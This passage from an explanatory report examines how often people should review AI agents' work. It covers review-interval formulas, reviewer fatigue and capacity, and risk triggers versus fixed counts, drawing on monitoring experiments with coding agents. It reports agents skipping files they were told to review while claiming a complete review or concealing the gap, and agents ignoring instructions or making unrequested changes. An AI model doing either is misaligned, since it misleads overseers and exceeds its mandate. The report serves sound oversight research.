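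The closest parallel to permission prompts is hospital prescribing software, which warns doctors about possible problems such as drug interactions. Doctors override most of these warnings, which, like prompts, are frequent, interrupt other work and are often irrelevant to the case. But overriding an irrelevant warning is the right decision, so a high override rate, like the 97% approval rate, doesn't by itself show that people are missing errors. The parallel supports removing pointless requests, but it is less relevant to a checkpoint that a reviewer reaches twice a day, with time set aside to read the contract.

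### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* draws on these problems to argue more broadly that using AI agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. Agents produce plans, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can read them. Repeated approval requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

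The argument also has a long-term part, which builds on what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to take over. A lawyer who only approves contracts written by agents might gradually get worse at spotting bad clauses. Developers also commonly use human feedback to train models, so careless approval could reinforce behaviour that the reviewer should have stopped.

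The evidence for the short-term part is fairly good. In Anthropic's experiment, the detection rate was low and fell over a session, and in the 36-person study, people who felt confident often missed defects. The long-term part is much less certain. The position paper relies mainly on research into other uses of AI and automation, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty", but that is a single impression. A proper test would follow the same reviewers for many months and plant comparable errors at the start and the end.

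Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than beginners, which is some evidence that regular use does not simply make people passive. But users who interrupt often may still miss the important errors, and people who stay with a product for 750 sessions may differ from those who quit early.

The paper recommends improving human review with interfaces that slow people down at important moments and help them regain an overview of the work. It also recommends that organisations rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue, and let them practise the underlying skills. These proposals would make each review more demanding, so a company would probably have to hold fewer reviews.

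### Could fewer reviews with better evidence work?

Reviewers might catch more errors if they had better evidence. The 36-person study supports this, because people who missed silent defects had little difficulty when an automatic check failed. A company could therefore try to make silent errors visible, for example with a check that compares the contract price with the price in the vendor's offer.

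The necessary evidence often already exists, as it did in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. A person who saw it might act on it where the agents did not, though the study did not test this. Wang and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the proposed effects, the checks already done, the remaining uncertainty and the decision required. For the contract, the reviewer could get one page with the amount and the account, evidence that the price matches the offer, a warning that finance has not confirmed the new account, and the question of whether to hold the payment.

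The agents should not be the only source for that page. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap, so just over half of all runs ended with a hidden omission. In another study they cite, agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Agents, like people, are therefore more likely to miss errors that look normal, and a reviewer who relies on an agent's account of its own checks may miss them too.

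Interfaces can also make people think before they approve. Some experiments have used cognitive forcing functions, which encourage people to consider a problem themselves before or while they receive the AI's help. Wang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that interface design affects how much people over-rely on AI. In a contract review, the software could have the manager enter the expected price before showing the agents' version. Those experiments studied AI-assisted decisions, not the review of a long chain of work by agents.

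The other response is to hold fewer, larger reviews. The best support comes from Anthropic's usage data, in which users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. A plan gives the user more to judge than a single command, which may be hard to assess without context. But the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that users are better at catching errors in plans. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, and they lose little by doing so before the work has started.

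Larger reviews also give the reviewer more to read, which makes errors easier to overlook. Someone who reviews all 30 steps of the contract at once might miss a wrong price that they would have noticed right after the first agent read it. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to plant the same errors in the same workflow, give reviewers the same total time, and vary only the number of reviews. None of the experiments described here did this, so any calculation of the best review interval has to assume how the detection rate changes with the size and number of reviews.

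A company can estimate its own detection rate by planting known errors in copies of real contracts, sending them to its usual reviewers without saying which contracts are the test copies, and counting how many errors they find. If reviewers found 15 of 50 planted errors, the estimate would be 30%, plus or minus about 13 percentage points. The errors should resemble the ones the company's agents actually make, since the detection rate for obvious mistakes would be a poor guide to how often reviewers catch a plausible wrong price. The copies also have to stay out of the live workflow, or the payment agent might act on any that reviewers wrongly approve.

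## How can the interval between reviews be calculated?

A review takes time even when it finds nothing, while an unnoticed error becomes more expensive to fix as agents build on it. The best interval minimizes the combined cost of reviews and errors. If the reviewer finds every error, a short formula gives this interval from the cost of a review, the error rate and the cost of redoing work. Realistic inputs give intervals ranging from two steps to a whole workflow, so no single number suits every case, but the formula shows which quantities a company has to measure.

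### A simple rule

Suppose a person reviews the agents' work after every k steps, and each review takes c seconds. Each step goes wrong with probability q. When the reviewer finds an error, the agents redo every step from the error onwards, which takes r seconds per step.

An error in the first step of an interval makes the agents redo k steps, and an error in the last step makes them redo one. The average is (k + 1)/2. Each interval contains about k·q errors, so its expected cost is c for the review plus k·q·r·(k + 1)/2 for the rework. Dividing by k gives the cost per step:

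c/k + q·r·(k + 1)/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer, and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

k = √(2c/(q·r))

With a 10-second review, 20 seconds of rework per step and an error rate of 2%, the best interval is about 7 steps. At an error rate of 0.5%, it is about 14 steps. The interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, so the error rate has to fall to a quarter for the interval to double.

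The table shows the cost per step for different intervals at the 2% error rate.

| Steps between reviews | Review time per step | Rework per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 s | 0.4 s | 10.4 s |
| 4 | 2.5 s | 1.0 s | 3.5 s |
| 7 | 1.4 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 10 | 1.0 s | 2.2 s | 3.2 s |
| 14 | 0.7 s | 3.0 s | 3.7 s |
| 30 | 0.3 s | 6.2 s | 6.5 s |

The total cost changes little near the minimum, which helps because companies rarely know their error rates precisely. A company that wrongly believed its error rate was 0.5% would review every 14 steps and pay about 23% more than necessary. However, reviewing every step costs more than three times the minimum, and waiting 30 steps costs about twice the minimum.

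Each agent in the vendor contract takes about six steps, so an interval of 7 steps means a review after roughly every agent, and an interval of 14 steps means one after every second or third agent. The rule gives no reason to count handoffs instead of steps, and the handoff limit that matches a given interval would change if the company divided the same work among ten agents instead of five.

The rule also requires k·q, the expected number of errors in an interval, to be small. It counts the rework for each error separately, even though redoing the work from the first error would also replace any later ones. At a 2% error rate, this overstates the rework by about 4% for an interval of 7 steps and by about 20% for 30 steps. The rule also leaves out new errors that the agents make while redoing the work, which understates the rework.

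### The same problem in computing and engineering

Computer engineers have used this formula since the 1970s to decide how often a long computation should save its state, so that it can restart from the last save after a crash. They call each save a checkpoint, although no person reviews anything. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified derivation of the result that Young published in 1974. The best time between saves is √(2·Tf·Ts), where Tf is the average time between failures and Ts is the time a save takes.

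Young's formula is the same rule in different units. If each step takes 20 seconds and 2% of steps fail, a failure occurs about every 1,000 seconds. If each save takes 10 seconds, the formula gives an interval between saves of about 141 seconds, or 7 steps.

Young's formula includes a factor of 2 because a failure destroys half an interval of work on average. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) points out that this average holds for any distribution of failures. That is useful for agents, because researchers still disagree about whether agents' failure rates rise or fall during a task. The formula is only a first-order approximation, and it works best when failures waste a small share of the total time.

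A misread price in a contract is harder to notice than a crash. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) studies computing errors that are detected only after a delay, and finds that Young's formula still works approximately if the delay is short compared with the time between errors. For very long delays, Saxena and colleagues find that the interval between saves should be at least as long as the delay. That advice does not suit human review. In computing, saving less often need not delay detection, but in the contract workflow the review detects the error, so a longer interval would also lengthen the delay.

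Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive a similar law for language-model agents in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. In their version, an agent that fails a check returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the whole interval. After an error, the agent therefore redoes k steps instead of about half of k, so the best interval is roughly √(c/(q·r)), without the factor of 2. In the earlier example, it would fall from 7 steps to 5. A reviewer who can tell only that something is wrong should therefore review more often than one who can identify the faulty step.

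They tested the law with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on chains of 16 arithmetic steps in which each step used the previous answer. About 4.9% of steps went wrong. The researchers counted each check as equal to 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. Of the intervals they measured, the ones that required the least total work were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, exactly as the law predicted. Error rates varied considerably across the chains, but a single average rate was enough to predict the best interval. A computer program did the checking and never missed an error, so the experiment supports the law's arithmetic but doesn't show how well the law describes human reviewers.

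Engineers face a related problem when they decide how often to inspect ageing structures. Inspections cost money, but damage grows between them, and an inspector can miss it. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) cites studies of single components in which inspecting at regular intervals, or whenever the probability of failure reached a fixed threshold, cost about as much as the best plans found by more complex methods. In an example from *Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components* (2020), the best regular schedule was an inspection every 11 years, with a complete repair whenever inspectors found damage.

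Regular intervals may therefore work reasonably well for agents too, if someone chooses their length carefully. The engineers could calculate 11 years because they had a model of how the damage develops and how likely an inspection is to reveal it, but most companies have no such model for their agents.

### Which costs to include

Review time usually has two parts. The reviewer first has to stop other work, open the file and recall what the agents are supposed to do, which takes about the same time whether the agents have completed three steps or thirty. The reviewer then reads the work, which takes longer when there is more of it.

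Only the fixed part of a review's cost belongs in c. If each step takes one second to read, reading adds one second per step no matter when the reviews take place. Suppose a company reviews every 7 steps and each review takes 10 seconds, of which 7 are reading. The fixed cost is 3 seconds, and the best interval is about 4 steps, not 7. If reading were the entire cost, delaying a review would save no time, so the reviewer should check every step. Zhao and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a checker whose cost is proportional to the length of the interval.

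The rework time r should include the time to find the error and the time to redo the work. If a reviewer reads through the interval from the beginning, a later error takes longer to find but leaves less work to redo. On average, searching and redoing each cover half the interval, so the company can add the two times per step. If finding an error takes 5 seconds per step and redoing takes 20, r is 25 seconds and the best interval is a little over 6 steps.

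Redoing work can also fail. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, measured the energy that agents used to recover after a temporary failure of a model or tool. In 30 tasks with a late tool error, continuing from the point of failure used 1,208 joules per run and led to a correct result 24 times. Repeating the interrupted part used 1,295 joules per run and led to a correct result 27 times. Repeating the work therefore used less energy per correct result, at 1,439 joules compared with 1,510.

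Which recovery method used the least energy also depended on when the failure happened. With the model they tested most fully, starting over used 22% less energy per correct result than continuing when the failure came early, but continuing used 24% less than starting over when it came late. The failures were interrupted calls rather than wrong decisions that a person discovered later, and the test measured energy rather than people's time. Still, the results suggest that a constant r is a simplification. A company should at least divide the cost of redoing a step by the chance that the second attempt succeeds.

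### Reviewers who miss errors

So far, the reviewer has found every error at the first opportunity. Now suppose that each review finds an error with probability d. The reviewer misses it 1/d − 1 times on average, and each miss lets the agents build on it for another k steps. An average error then leads to k·(1/d − 1/2) + 1/2 steps of rework, and the best interval becomes:

k = √(c/(q·r·(1/d − 1/2)))

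If d is 1, this is the original rule. A lower d makes the best interval shorter. In the example with 2% errors, it falls from 7 steps to about 4 if reviewers find half the errors, and to about 2 if they find 17%, roughly the detection rate of Anthropic's testers early in their sessions.

The calculation assumes, perhaps far too optimistically, that a second review is as likely to find an error as the first. Suppose reviewers always find the half of errors that are obvious and never find the half that look plausible. The detection rate is still 50%, but extra reviews don't catch any of the plausible errors. Only the obvious errors affect the choice of interval, so the effective error rate is 1% and the best interval is 10 steps.

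The same detection rate can therefore justify an interval of either 4 or 10 steps. A company that tests its reviewers with planted errors could find out which is closer to correct by sending the missed errors through a second review. If the second review rarely catches them, changing what reviewers see or check would help more than adding reviews.

The formula also assumes that d doesn't change with the interval. If frequent reviews make people less attentive, shorter intervals can make matters worse. Suppose a review still takes 10 seconds, rework still takes 20 seconds per step and the error rate is still 2%, but reviewers find half the errors when they check every 8 steps.

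| Interval | Detection rate | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 50% | 6.3 s |
| 4 steps | 50% | 5.1 s |
| 4 steps | 37% | 6.3 s |
| 4 steps | 20% | 9.9 s |

Halving the interval saves money if the detection rate stays at 50%. If the rate drops below about 37%, the company loses money, and at 20% the cost rises by more than half. When halving the interval also halves the detection rate, errors go undetected for at least as many steps as before, and the company pays for twice as many reviews.

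These detection rates are invented. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts did not vary the number of steps between prompts, so it cannot show where the break-even point lies for any real workflow. If very long intervals lower the detection rate too, the best interval may lie in the middle, and a company could find it only by measuring detection at several intervals.

### A model based on how people check agents

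Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a more detailed model after watching eight people use real agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Participants checked every step of the first task, but after that they saw the results only at the end, which left seven of the eight dissatisfied. One complained that the agent should have stopped earlier so they could explain what they meant. Checking every step did not appeal to participants either, and another said that if they had to do that, "I'd rather do it myself."

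Most participants handled errors in the same order:

- **Confirm:** they compared the result with what they wanted.
- **Diagnose:** if something was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
- **Correct:** they told the agent what to change.
- **Redo:** the agent repeated the work from the faulty step onwards.

The model calculates how much time this process will take for any choice of review points. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next review after step j. Let V(x) be the shortest expected time needed to finish the task when the user has verified everything up to step x. For constant costs, the expected time is:

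T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error)·V(j) + Σ P(first error at m)·[(m − i)·diagnose + correct + (j − m + 1)·redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m at which the first error could occur. For an error at step m, the user inspects m − i steps, and the agent redoes j − m + 1. The calculation then continues from step m − 1, the last one known to be correct, so the model allows for further errors during the redo. The model omits the time for explaining corrections from the choice of review points, because the user has to explain each one no matter when the review takes place. A computer can find the best schedule by working backwards from the last step.

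The model is based on several assumptions. Outputs are clearly right or wrong, and an error invalidates every later step until someone corrects it. Users don't know the task well enough to skip ahead while diagnosing, and they never need to recheck a step they have verified. The model has no detection rate, so the assumption is that users notice every error when they review. But in the observations that led to the model, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

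### Working through their example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the model with a five-step task in which confirming, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take 1 unit of time. The last two steps, which each have an 85% chance of success, show why reviewing less often can save time.

If the user reviews each step separately, one step takes an expected t units. The review takes one unit, and there is a 15% chance of an error, which adds one unit for diagnosis, one for redoing the step and another t for reviewing the redone step. So t = 1 + 0.15·(2 + t), which gives 1.53 units for one step and 3.06 for two.

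If the user reviews only after both steps, there are three possibilities:

- Both steps are right (72.25%), and the work is finished.
- The first step is wrong (15%). The user inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the calculation starts again for both.
- Only the second step is wrong (12.75%). The user inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and one step remains at risk, with an expected cost of 1.53.

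The expected time T is therefore 1 + 0.15·(3 + T) + 0.1275·(3 + 1.53), which gives 2.39 units. Reviewing both steps together saves about 22%, even though each step has a fairly high chance of error. If a confirmation took less than about a third of a unit, reviewing each step would be faster.

The first three steps succeed with probabilities of 70%, 70% and 90%. Solving the equation for the whole task gives these expected times:

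| Review points | Expected time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 8.96 units |
| After step 5 only | 9.68 units |
| After steps 2 and 5 | 7.51 units |

Reviewing after steps 2 and 5 is the best schedule, although the best place for the next review can change after a correction. Zhou and colleagues print a different schedule, in which the user verifies step 2 and then reviews again after step 3. Their equation gives 3.72 units for the work remaining after step 2 is verified, compared with 3.22 if the user waits until step 5. The printed schedule therefore seems to be a mistake or to use inputs other than the ones they state.

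The square-root rule comes close to the best schedule here. The average error rate is 20%, and diagnosing and redoing a step together take 2 units, so the rule gives a review about every 2.2 steps. The best schedule has intervals of 2 and 3 steps. The close match is lucky, since errors are much too frequent for the rule's approximation to be reliable.

### What the experiment found

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules with 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Participants did each kind of task twice, once with reviews during the task and once with a review only at the end. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. The researchers estimated the agents' accuracy from earlier runs and measured confirmation and diagnosis times in a pilot with 10 people.

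Reviewing during the task cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds with review only at the end to 229 seconds. The time fell by 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for Overcooked, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred the earlier reviews.

Reviewing during the task saved about 29% of the time when the error occurred early and about 2% when it occurred in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when it occurred late. When an error happens near the end, the earlier reviews find nothing, and a review at the end would have caught it almost as quickly.

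Participants spent more time on confirmation overall, but 17% less on diagnosis and 22% less on waiting for the agent to redo work. Each confirmation took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to consider. This supports separating the fixed time each review takes from the time spent reading.

The experiment has three limitations. First, the agents were simulated. Participants saw prepared screenshots with errors at chosen points, so an agent never noticed its own mistake or responded badly to a correction. Second, every run in the main comparison contained an error. Each participant also had one error-free run, so that they would not always expect an error. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would have no error, and reviews during those runs would only add time. Third, some real runs would contain several errors, which could make earlier reviews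 more valuable.

Second, the model accounts only for time. In the contract workflow, redoing a negotiation may take a few minutes, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. If each review took a fixed three minutes, the square-root rule would give an interval of 30 steps at a 2% error rate. The company would then review the whole contract once, after the payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should include losses other than time and require a review before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

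Third, no group reviewed at a simple fixed interval, such as every four steps. The experiment shows that reviews during a task can beat a single review at the end, but not that people need a model to place them. Simulations in the study suggest that exact placement matters little. The researchers ran their schedules and randomly placed ones 5,000 times each, and the optimised schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which had the same number of reviews. The simulations rely on the model's assumptions, so they can't show how real users would respond, but they are consistent with the finding from structural inspections that a simple schedule can perform almost as well as a complex one.

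### Should the intervals be equal?

A company that has decided how many reviews it can do still has to decide when to do them. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) studies this problem for work such as writing a paper, where the user knows what they want but cannot explain all of it at the start. The longer the agent works without feedback, the further it may drift from what the user wants.

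In the model, the best intervals between reviews are nearly equal if reviewing takes almost no effort. If each review takes more effort than the last, because the user has to read a longer draft every time, the intervals should stay the same or grow as the work goes on. If the effort rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the very beginning.

Luo and Ding tested several ways to schedule three reviews while building ten web pages, each in ten stages. Pages reviewed after stages 1, 3 and 6 averaged 7.74 out of 10 for quality. The average was 7.56 with reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8, and 6.58 with all three reviews near the end. Pages without reviews averaged 4.36.

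The gap between the first two scores is smaller than the uncertainty in either, and another schedule with growing intervals scored only 7.04. The results therefore support avoiding late reviews more clearly than they support growing intervals. In a second test, on sections of research papers, quality differed little among the schedules with reviews. Language models stood in for the human reviewer and also graded the results, so the experiments did not measure human fatigue or attention.

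The argument for growing intervals applies only if the reviewer rereads everything at each review. In the contract workflow, a manager who checks only what has changed since the last review has no such reason to review less often toward the end, when the payment is made. A company might also want to change the interval while the work is in progress. In tests with an automated monitor for coding agents, *Cadence* (2026) found that the best interval depended on how well the run was going.

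### Are there enough reviewers?

A review interval is useful only if people have time to do the reviews. Suppose a company runs 40 contract workflows an hour, each with 12 handoffs, and a person reviews the work after every 3 handoffs. Each workflow then needs 4 reviews, which makes 160 reviews an hour. At 3 minutes each, they take 480 minutes of work every hour, so the company needs 8 people reviewing full-time.

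*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the general condition that the number of items needing review, multiplied by the time each one requires, must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Otherwise, some items go without review or each gets less attention, so reviewers are less likely to detect errors. With 5 reviewers instead of 8, the company could either complete 100 of the 160 reviews properly or spend less than two minutes on each.

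The second choice might lead reviewers to miss more problems. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Patent examination differs from reviewing an agent's work, but both require a person to look for problems that may not be obvious.

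Even 8 reviewers would probably be too few, because the calculation leaves no time for breaks and assumes that work arrives at a steady rate. If several contracts arrive together, a queue forms, and reviewers who are already busy every minute can never clear it. If reviewers were busy 80% of the time, the company would need 10. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this queueing effect and notes that every extra minute spent on one review delays all the tasks behind it. Its model predicts that reviewers will respond to a longer queue by checking fewer of the AI's outputs, so the actual interval could become longer than the official 3 handoffs.

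Longer official intervals reduce the workload, but by less than they reduce the number of reviews. Suppose the 3-minute review consists of 1 minute to get started and 40 seconds to read each handoff.

| Handoffs between reviews | Reviews per hour | Time per review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 1 min 40 s | 13.3 |
| 3 | 160 | 3 min | 8 |
| 6 | 80 | 5 min | 6.7 |
| 12 | 40 | 9 min | 6 |

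Doubling the interval from 3 handoffs to 6 halves the number of reviews but reduces the number of reviewers needed by only about a sixth. Reading alone takes 320 minutes of reviewer time per hour, and 5 reviewers have only 300, so a company with 5 could not check all the work at any interval. It would have to run fewer workflows, make the work quicker to read, or choose which parts to leave unreviewed.

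## Is a fixed count better than review triggered by risk?

Neither a fixed count nor a risk trigger is enough by itself for work that includes an irreversible action. A trigger can stop a payment just before it happens, but it responds only to risks its designer thought of, whereas a fixed count works even when nobody has noticed a problem but stops the work at points that have little to do with danger. Experiments on coding agents have sometimes favoured fixed counts and sometimes triggers. They also suggest that being able to block a bad action matters at least as much as when the check happens.

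### Both rules on the vendor contract

The case for a fixed count is mostly practical. The software needs only a counter, and with a limit of ten steps, an auditor can tell from the log whether a person reviewed the work after every tenth step. The count also doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, so an agent that reports high confidence in a wrong price still has to stop at step 10. Review triggered by risk needs a list of dangerous actions, a threshold, or a model that scores risk, and each of these can be wrong.

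Suppose a person reviews the vendor contract after every ten steps, and the payment agent sends the money at step 28. The first review interrupts the legal check halfway through, before there is any finding to judge. The second comes at step 20, when the approving agent has barely started. The third comes at step 30, two steps after the payment, so none of the reviews could examine the payment before it was sent. Early steps can be dangerous too. If the reading agent emails the confidential contract to the wrong address at step 2, the first review comes eight steps later.

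A trigger on payments and outgoing emails would pause the work before either action. But it would not start a review when the reading agent misreads the price at step 3, so a person would first see the wrong price at step 28.

### Inspection every few steps on 300 coding tasks

*Cadence* is the most direct test of different intervals, but it used a model as the checker. "Inspection" here means a check by a model, while "review" still means a check by a person. The researchers gave a coding agent running on GPT-5-mini 300 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. After every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps, GPT-5.2 read the bug report and the agent's recent steps and added advice. A task counted as solved if the repaired code passed the project's tests.

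In an initial run without inspections, the agent solved 145 tasks and failed 155. The researchers reported later results separately for these two groups. Among the tasks it had failed, the agent solved 23.87% with an inspection every 3 steps, but only 14.19% with one every 15 steps. Among the tasks it had already solved, it solved at least 88.28% again at every interval. Going from 3 steps to 15 also reduced the amount of text the models processed by about a third. The researchers conclude that no single interval suits all runs, because only struggling runs need frequent inspection.

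The data don't fully support that conclusion. The same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so an earlier result is an imperfect measure of the task's difficulty. Suppose 60 of the 300 tasks are toss-ups for this agent, and about 30 of them land in each group. On a second run with no inspections, the agent would solve about 15 of the 30 in the failed group and fail about 15 of the 30 in the solved group. Chance alone would produce a success rate of about 10% in the failed group and 90% in the solved group, close to the results with an inspection every 15 steps. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to run the agent a second time without inspections and compare the results.

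The difference between intervals is better evidence, because the agent faced the same 155 tasks each time. It solved 37 of them with the shortest interval and 22 with the longest. If the runs were independent, the true gap could be about 1 to 18 percentage points. The total number of tasks solved also avoids the grouping problem, since lucky and unlucky reruns should roughly cancel out. The agent solved 145 tasks without inspections, at least 150 with an inspection every 15 steps, and at least 165 with one every 3 steps.

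These numbers can't be used to set a review interval for people. GPT-5.2 does not get tired after fifty inspections, and besides approving or rejecting, it advised a weaker model on how to fix the bug. Part of the gain may therefore come from this extra help, which a manager reviewing a contract may not be able to give.

### An interval that depends on the last inspection

Because a company cannot know in advance which contracts will go well, *Cadence* proposes a monitor that adjusts the interval between inspections as the work proceeds. The monitor first inspects the work at step 5, after the agent has proposed an action but before it carries it out. If the work is on track or has only minor problems, the monitor lets the action go ahead, adds advice, and lengthens the next interval by two steps, up to a maximum of 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards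 the action, tells the agent to propose another, and resets the interval to 5.

The main tests used a weaker agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without inspections, it solved 17% of the tasks. The table compares monitors that could only advise with monitors that could also block an action.

| Schedule | Solved, advice only | Solved, with blocking | Inspections per task, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
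| Every 3 steps | 33.3% | 45.7% | 12.5 |
| Every 5 steps | 34.0% | 42.0% | 8.0 |
| Every 7 steps | 26.3% | 33.3% | 5.1 |
| Adaptive | 35.0% | 42.3% | 5.9 |

Agents solved about as many tasks on the adaptive schedule as with an inspection every 5 steps, with about a quarter fewer inspections. They solved slightly more with an inspection every 3 steps, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24), and this took more than twice as many inspections as the adaptive schedule. The adaptive schedule's main benefit is therefore fewer inspections. The gap between monitors that could block and those that could only advise was larger, at 7 to 12 percentage points on every schedule. Some of that gap may have other causes on the fixed schedules, where the advice-only monitors were separate baselines, but the adaptive comparison changed only the kind of intervention.

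The benefit also depends on the settings and the agent. When the interval grew by six steps after each good inspection instead of two, the agent solved only 34% of tasks with the adaptive monitor. With the stronger GPT-5-mini agent, the original settings raised the number of solved tasks from 145 to 159. That is no better than the first experiment, where a simpler monitor that inspected every 3 steps led to 165 or more solved tasks, but used about a quarter more text.

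The researchers also examined 284 failed runs from two coding agents. In 23, the run ended before the first inspection. In 141, the monitor misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor advice, and in 120 the agent received good advice but didn't fully carry it out. By this classification, bad timing caused only about 8% of the failures. All 23 runs that ended before an inspection came from an agent that can make several tool calls per step, and the researchers suggest counting tool calls as well as steps. A handoff limit would have the same problem if one agent did most of the work between two handoffs.

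The adaptive rule has a serious weakness when applied to the vendor contract. If every inspection goes well, inspections fall at steps 5, 12, 21 and 32, so the payment at step 28 would go out without one. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that each kind of action needs its own track record, since hundreds of successful restarts of a service are no evidence that an agent can safely change a password. Jarmak also argues that some actions should always require human approval, however good the record. By that standard, no record of correct reading and legal checking would justify letting the payment agent pay without review.

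### What each trigger catches and misses

ITmedia (2026), in an article based on advice from the research firm Gartner, lists several possible triggers for review: low confidence, sensitive topics, actions outside the agent's permitted scope, high value and random sampling. It treats approval before a consequential action separately, as a question of where to place the checkpoint. The advice includes no measurements, but the contract shows how the main options differ.

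| Trigger | What would start a review | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | The payment agent is about to send money | A wrong price, until the very end |
| Value at stake | A payment exceeds $10,000 | A $50,000 price misread as $5,000 |
| Low confidence | The legal checker is unsure about a clause | A confident misreading |
| Departure from scope | The negotiator changes terms it was told to leave alone | Bad work on the assigned terms |
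| Random sampling | The software selects one contract in 20 | Errors in the other 19 |

Triggering review on irreversible actions causes few interruptions, since such actions made up only 0.8% of the tool calls that Anthropic studied. But a company using agents has to know which tools can cause irreversible effects, which is easy for a tool called "send payment" and harder for an agent that can run any command on a computer. A value threshold can fail if the software checks an amount that the agents got wrong, so it works better if the software takes the amount from an independent source, such as the vendor's original offer.

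Using low confidence to trigger review depends on how well the agent's stated confidence tracks its errors, which Chatrath and colleagues found to vary between models. A separate model can predict whether a run is about to fail, but a good prediction doesn't guarantee that interrupting the run will help. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained such a model. Given one step from a failed run and one from a successful run, it rated the step from the failed run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or warned the agent that it would probably fail.

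On questions that required several pieces of information, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the type of intervention. On simulated household tasks, another agent's success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% at best. The interruptions helped some failing runs succeed but also caused failures in runs that would have succeeded.

Vasudev and colleagues express this trade-off in a formula. Let p be the share of runs that fail without interruptions, r the share of those that interruptions rescue, and d the share of successful runs that interruptions spoil. The change in the success rate is:

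p·r − (1 − p)·d

Interrupting an agent can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also derail one that would have succeeded. If r is the share of failing runs that interruptions rescue and d is the share of succeeding runs they derail, interruptions help only if the agent's failure rate without them is greater than d / (r + d). In a trial on 50 household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so interruptions would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, which is above that threshold.

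A person who explains what is wrong should do much better than a warning alone. But suppose review fixes half of the bad contracts and spoils 5% of the good ones, perhaps because the reviewer "corrects" a clause that was right. Review would increase the number of correct contracts only if more than about 9% of them went wrong without it. This calculation counts every contract equally, so a company might still accept a few spoiled contracts to prevent one large payment to the wrong account.

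Agents depart from their instructions often enough to matter. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify almost 43,000 runs of coding agents at Meta. The model flagged 16% of runs for not following the user's instructions and 6.6% for making changes nobody had asked for. The study required at least 80% of flags to be correct, so up to one in five could be a false alarm. Reviewing every run flagged for ignored instructions would mean reviewing about one run in six. Software can enforce some boundaries exactly, such as a ban on writing to certain folders, but it takes judgment to decide whether a negotiating agent that offers faster payment in return for a discount has exceeded its instructions.

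Random sampling is a poor way to stop any particular error, but it can show how often the other triggers miss errors. Jarmak advises companies to sample cases the monitor did not flag, including the types it is most likely to get wrong.

### Rules that never fire, and rules that fire too often

Some monitors look for patterns in the agent's behaviour. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents one called LivePlan. It has rules for ten patterns, such as repeating the same action, submitting a repair without testing it, or spending more than seven steps in a row on one phase of the work. When a rule fires, a model usually writes advice, and LivePlan blocks the action if the pattern is serious.

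*Cadence* tested LivePlan on the same 300 bug reports. The agent failed on 152, and in 35 of those failures no rule fired. In those 35 runs, the agent repaired the wrong piece of code, repaired the right piece incorrectly or fixed only part of the problem, without any suspicious pattern in its actions. A misread price would show no suspicious pattern either, since the agent could open the contract once, copy the wrong number and move on. The other 117 runs failed even though at least one rule had fired, so a rule firing doesn't guarantee that the agent will succeed.

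The rules are also not very selective. In Liu and colleagues' tests on a harder set of bug reports, LivePlan consulted the advising model in 83% to 94% of runs, depending on the agent. If each consultation had been a human review, people would have reviewed nearly every task at least once. They would still have done fewer reviews than under a fixed count, because LivePlan averaged 1.5 to 3 interventions per run, while a monitor that consulted the model every five steps averaged 3 to 7.

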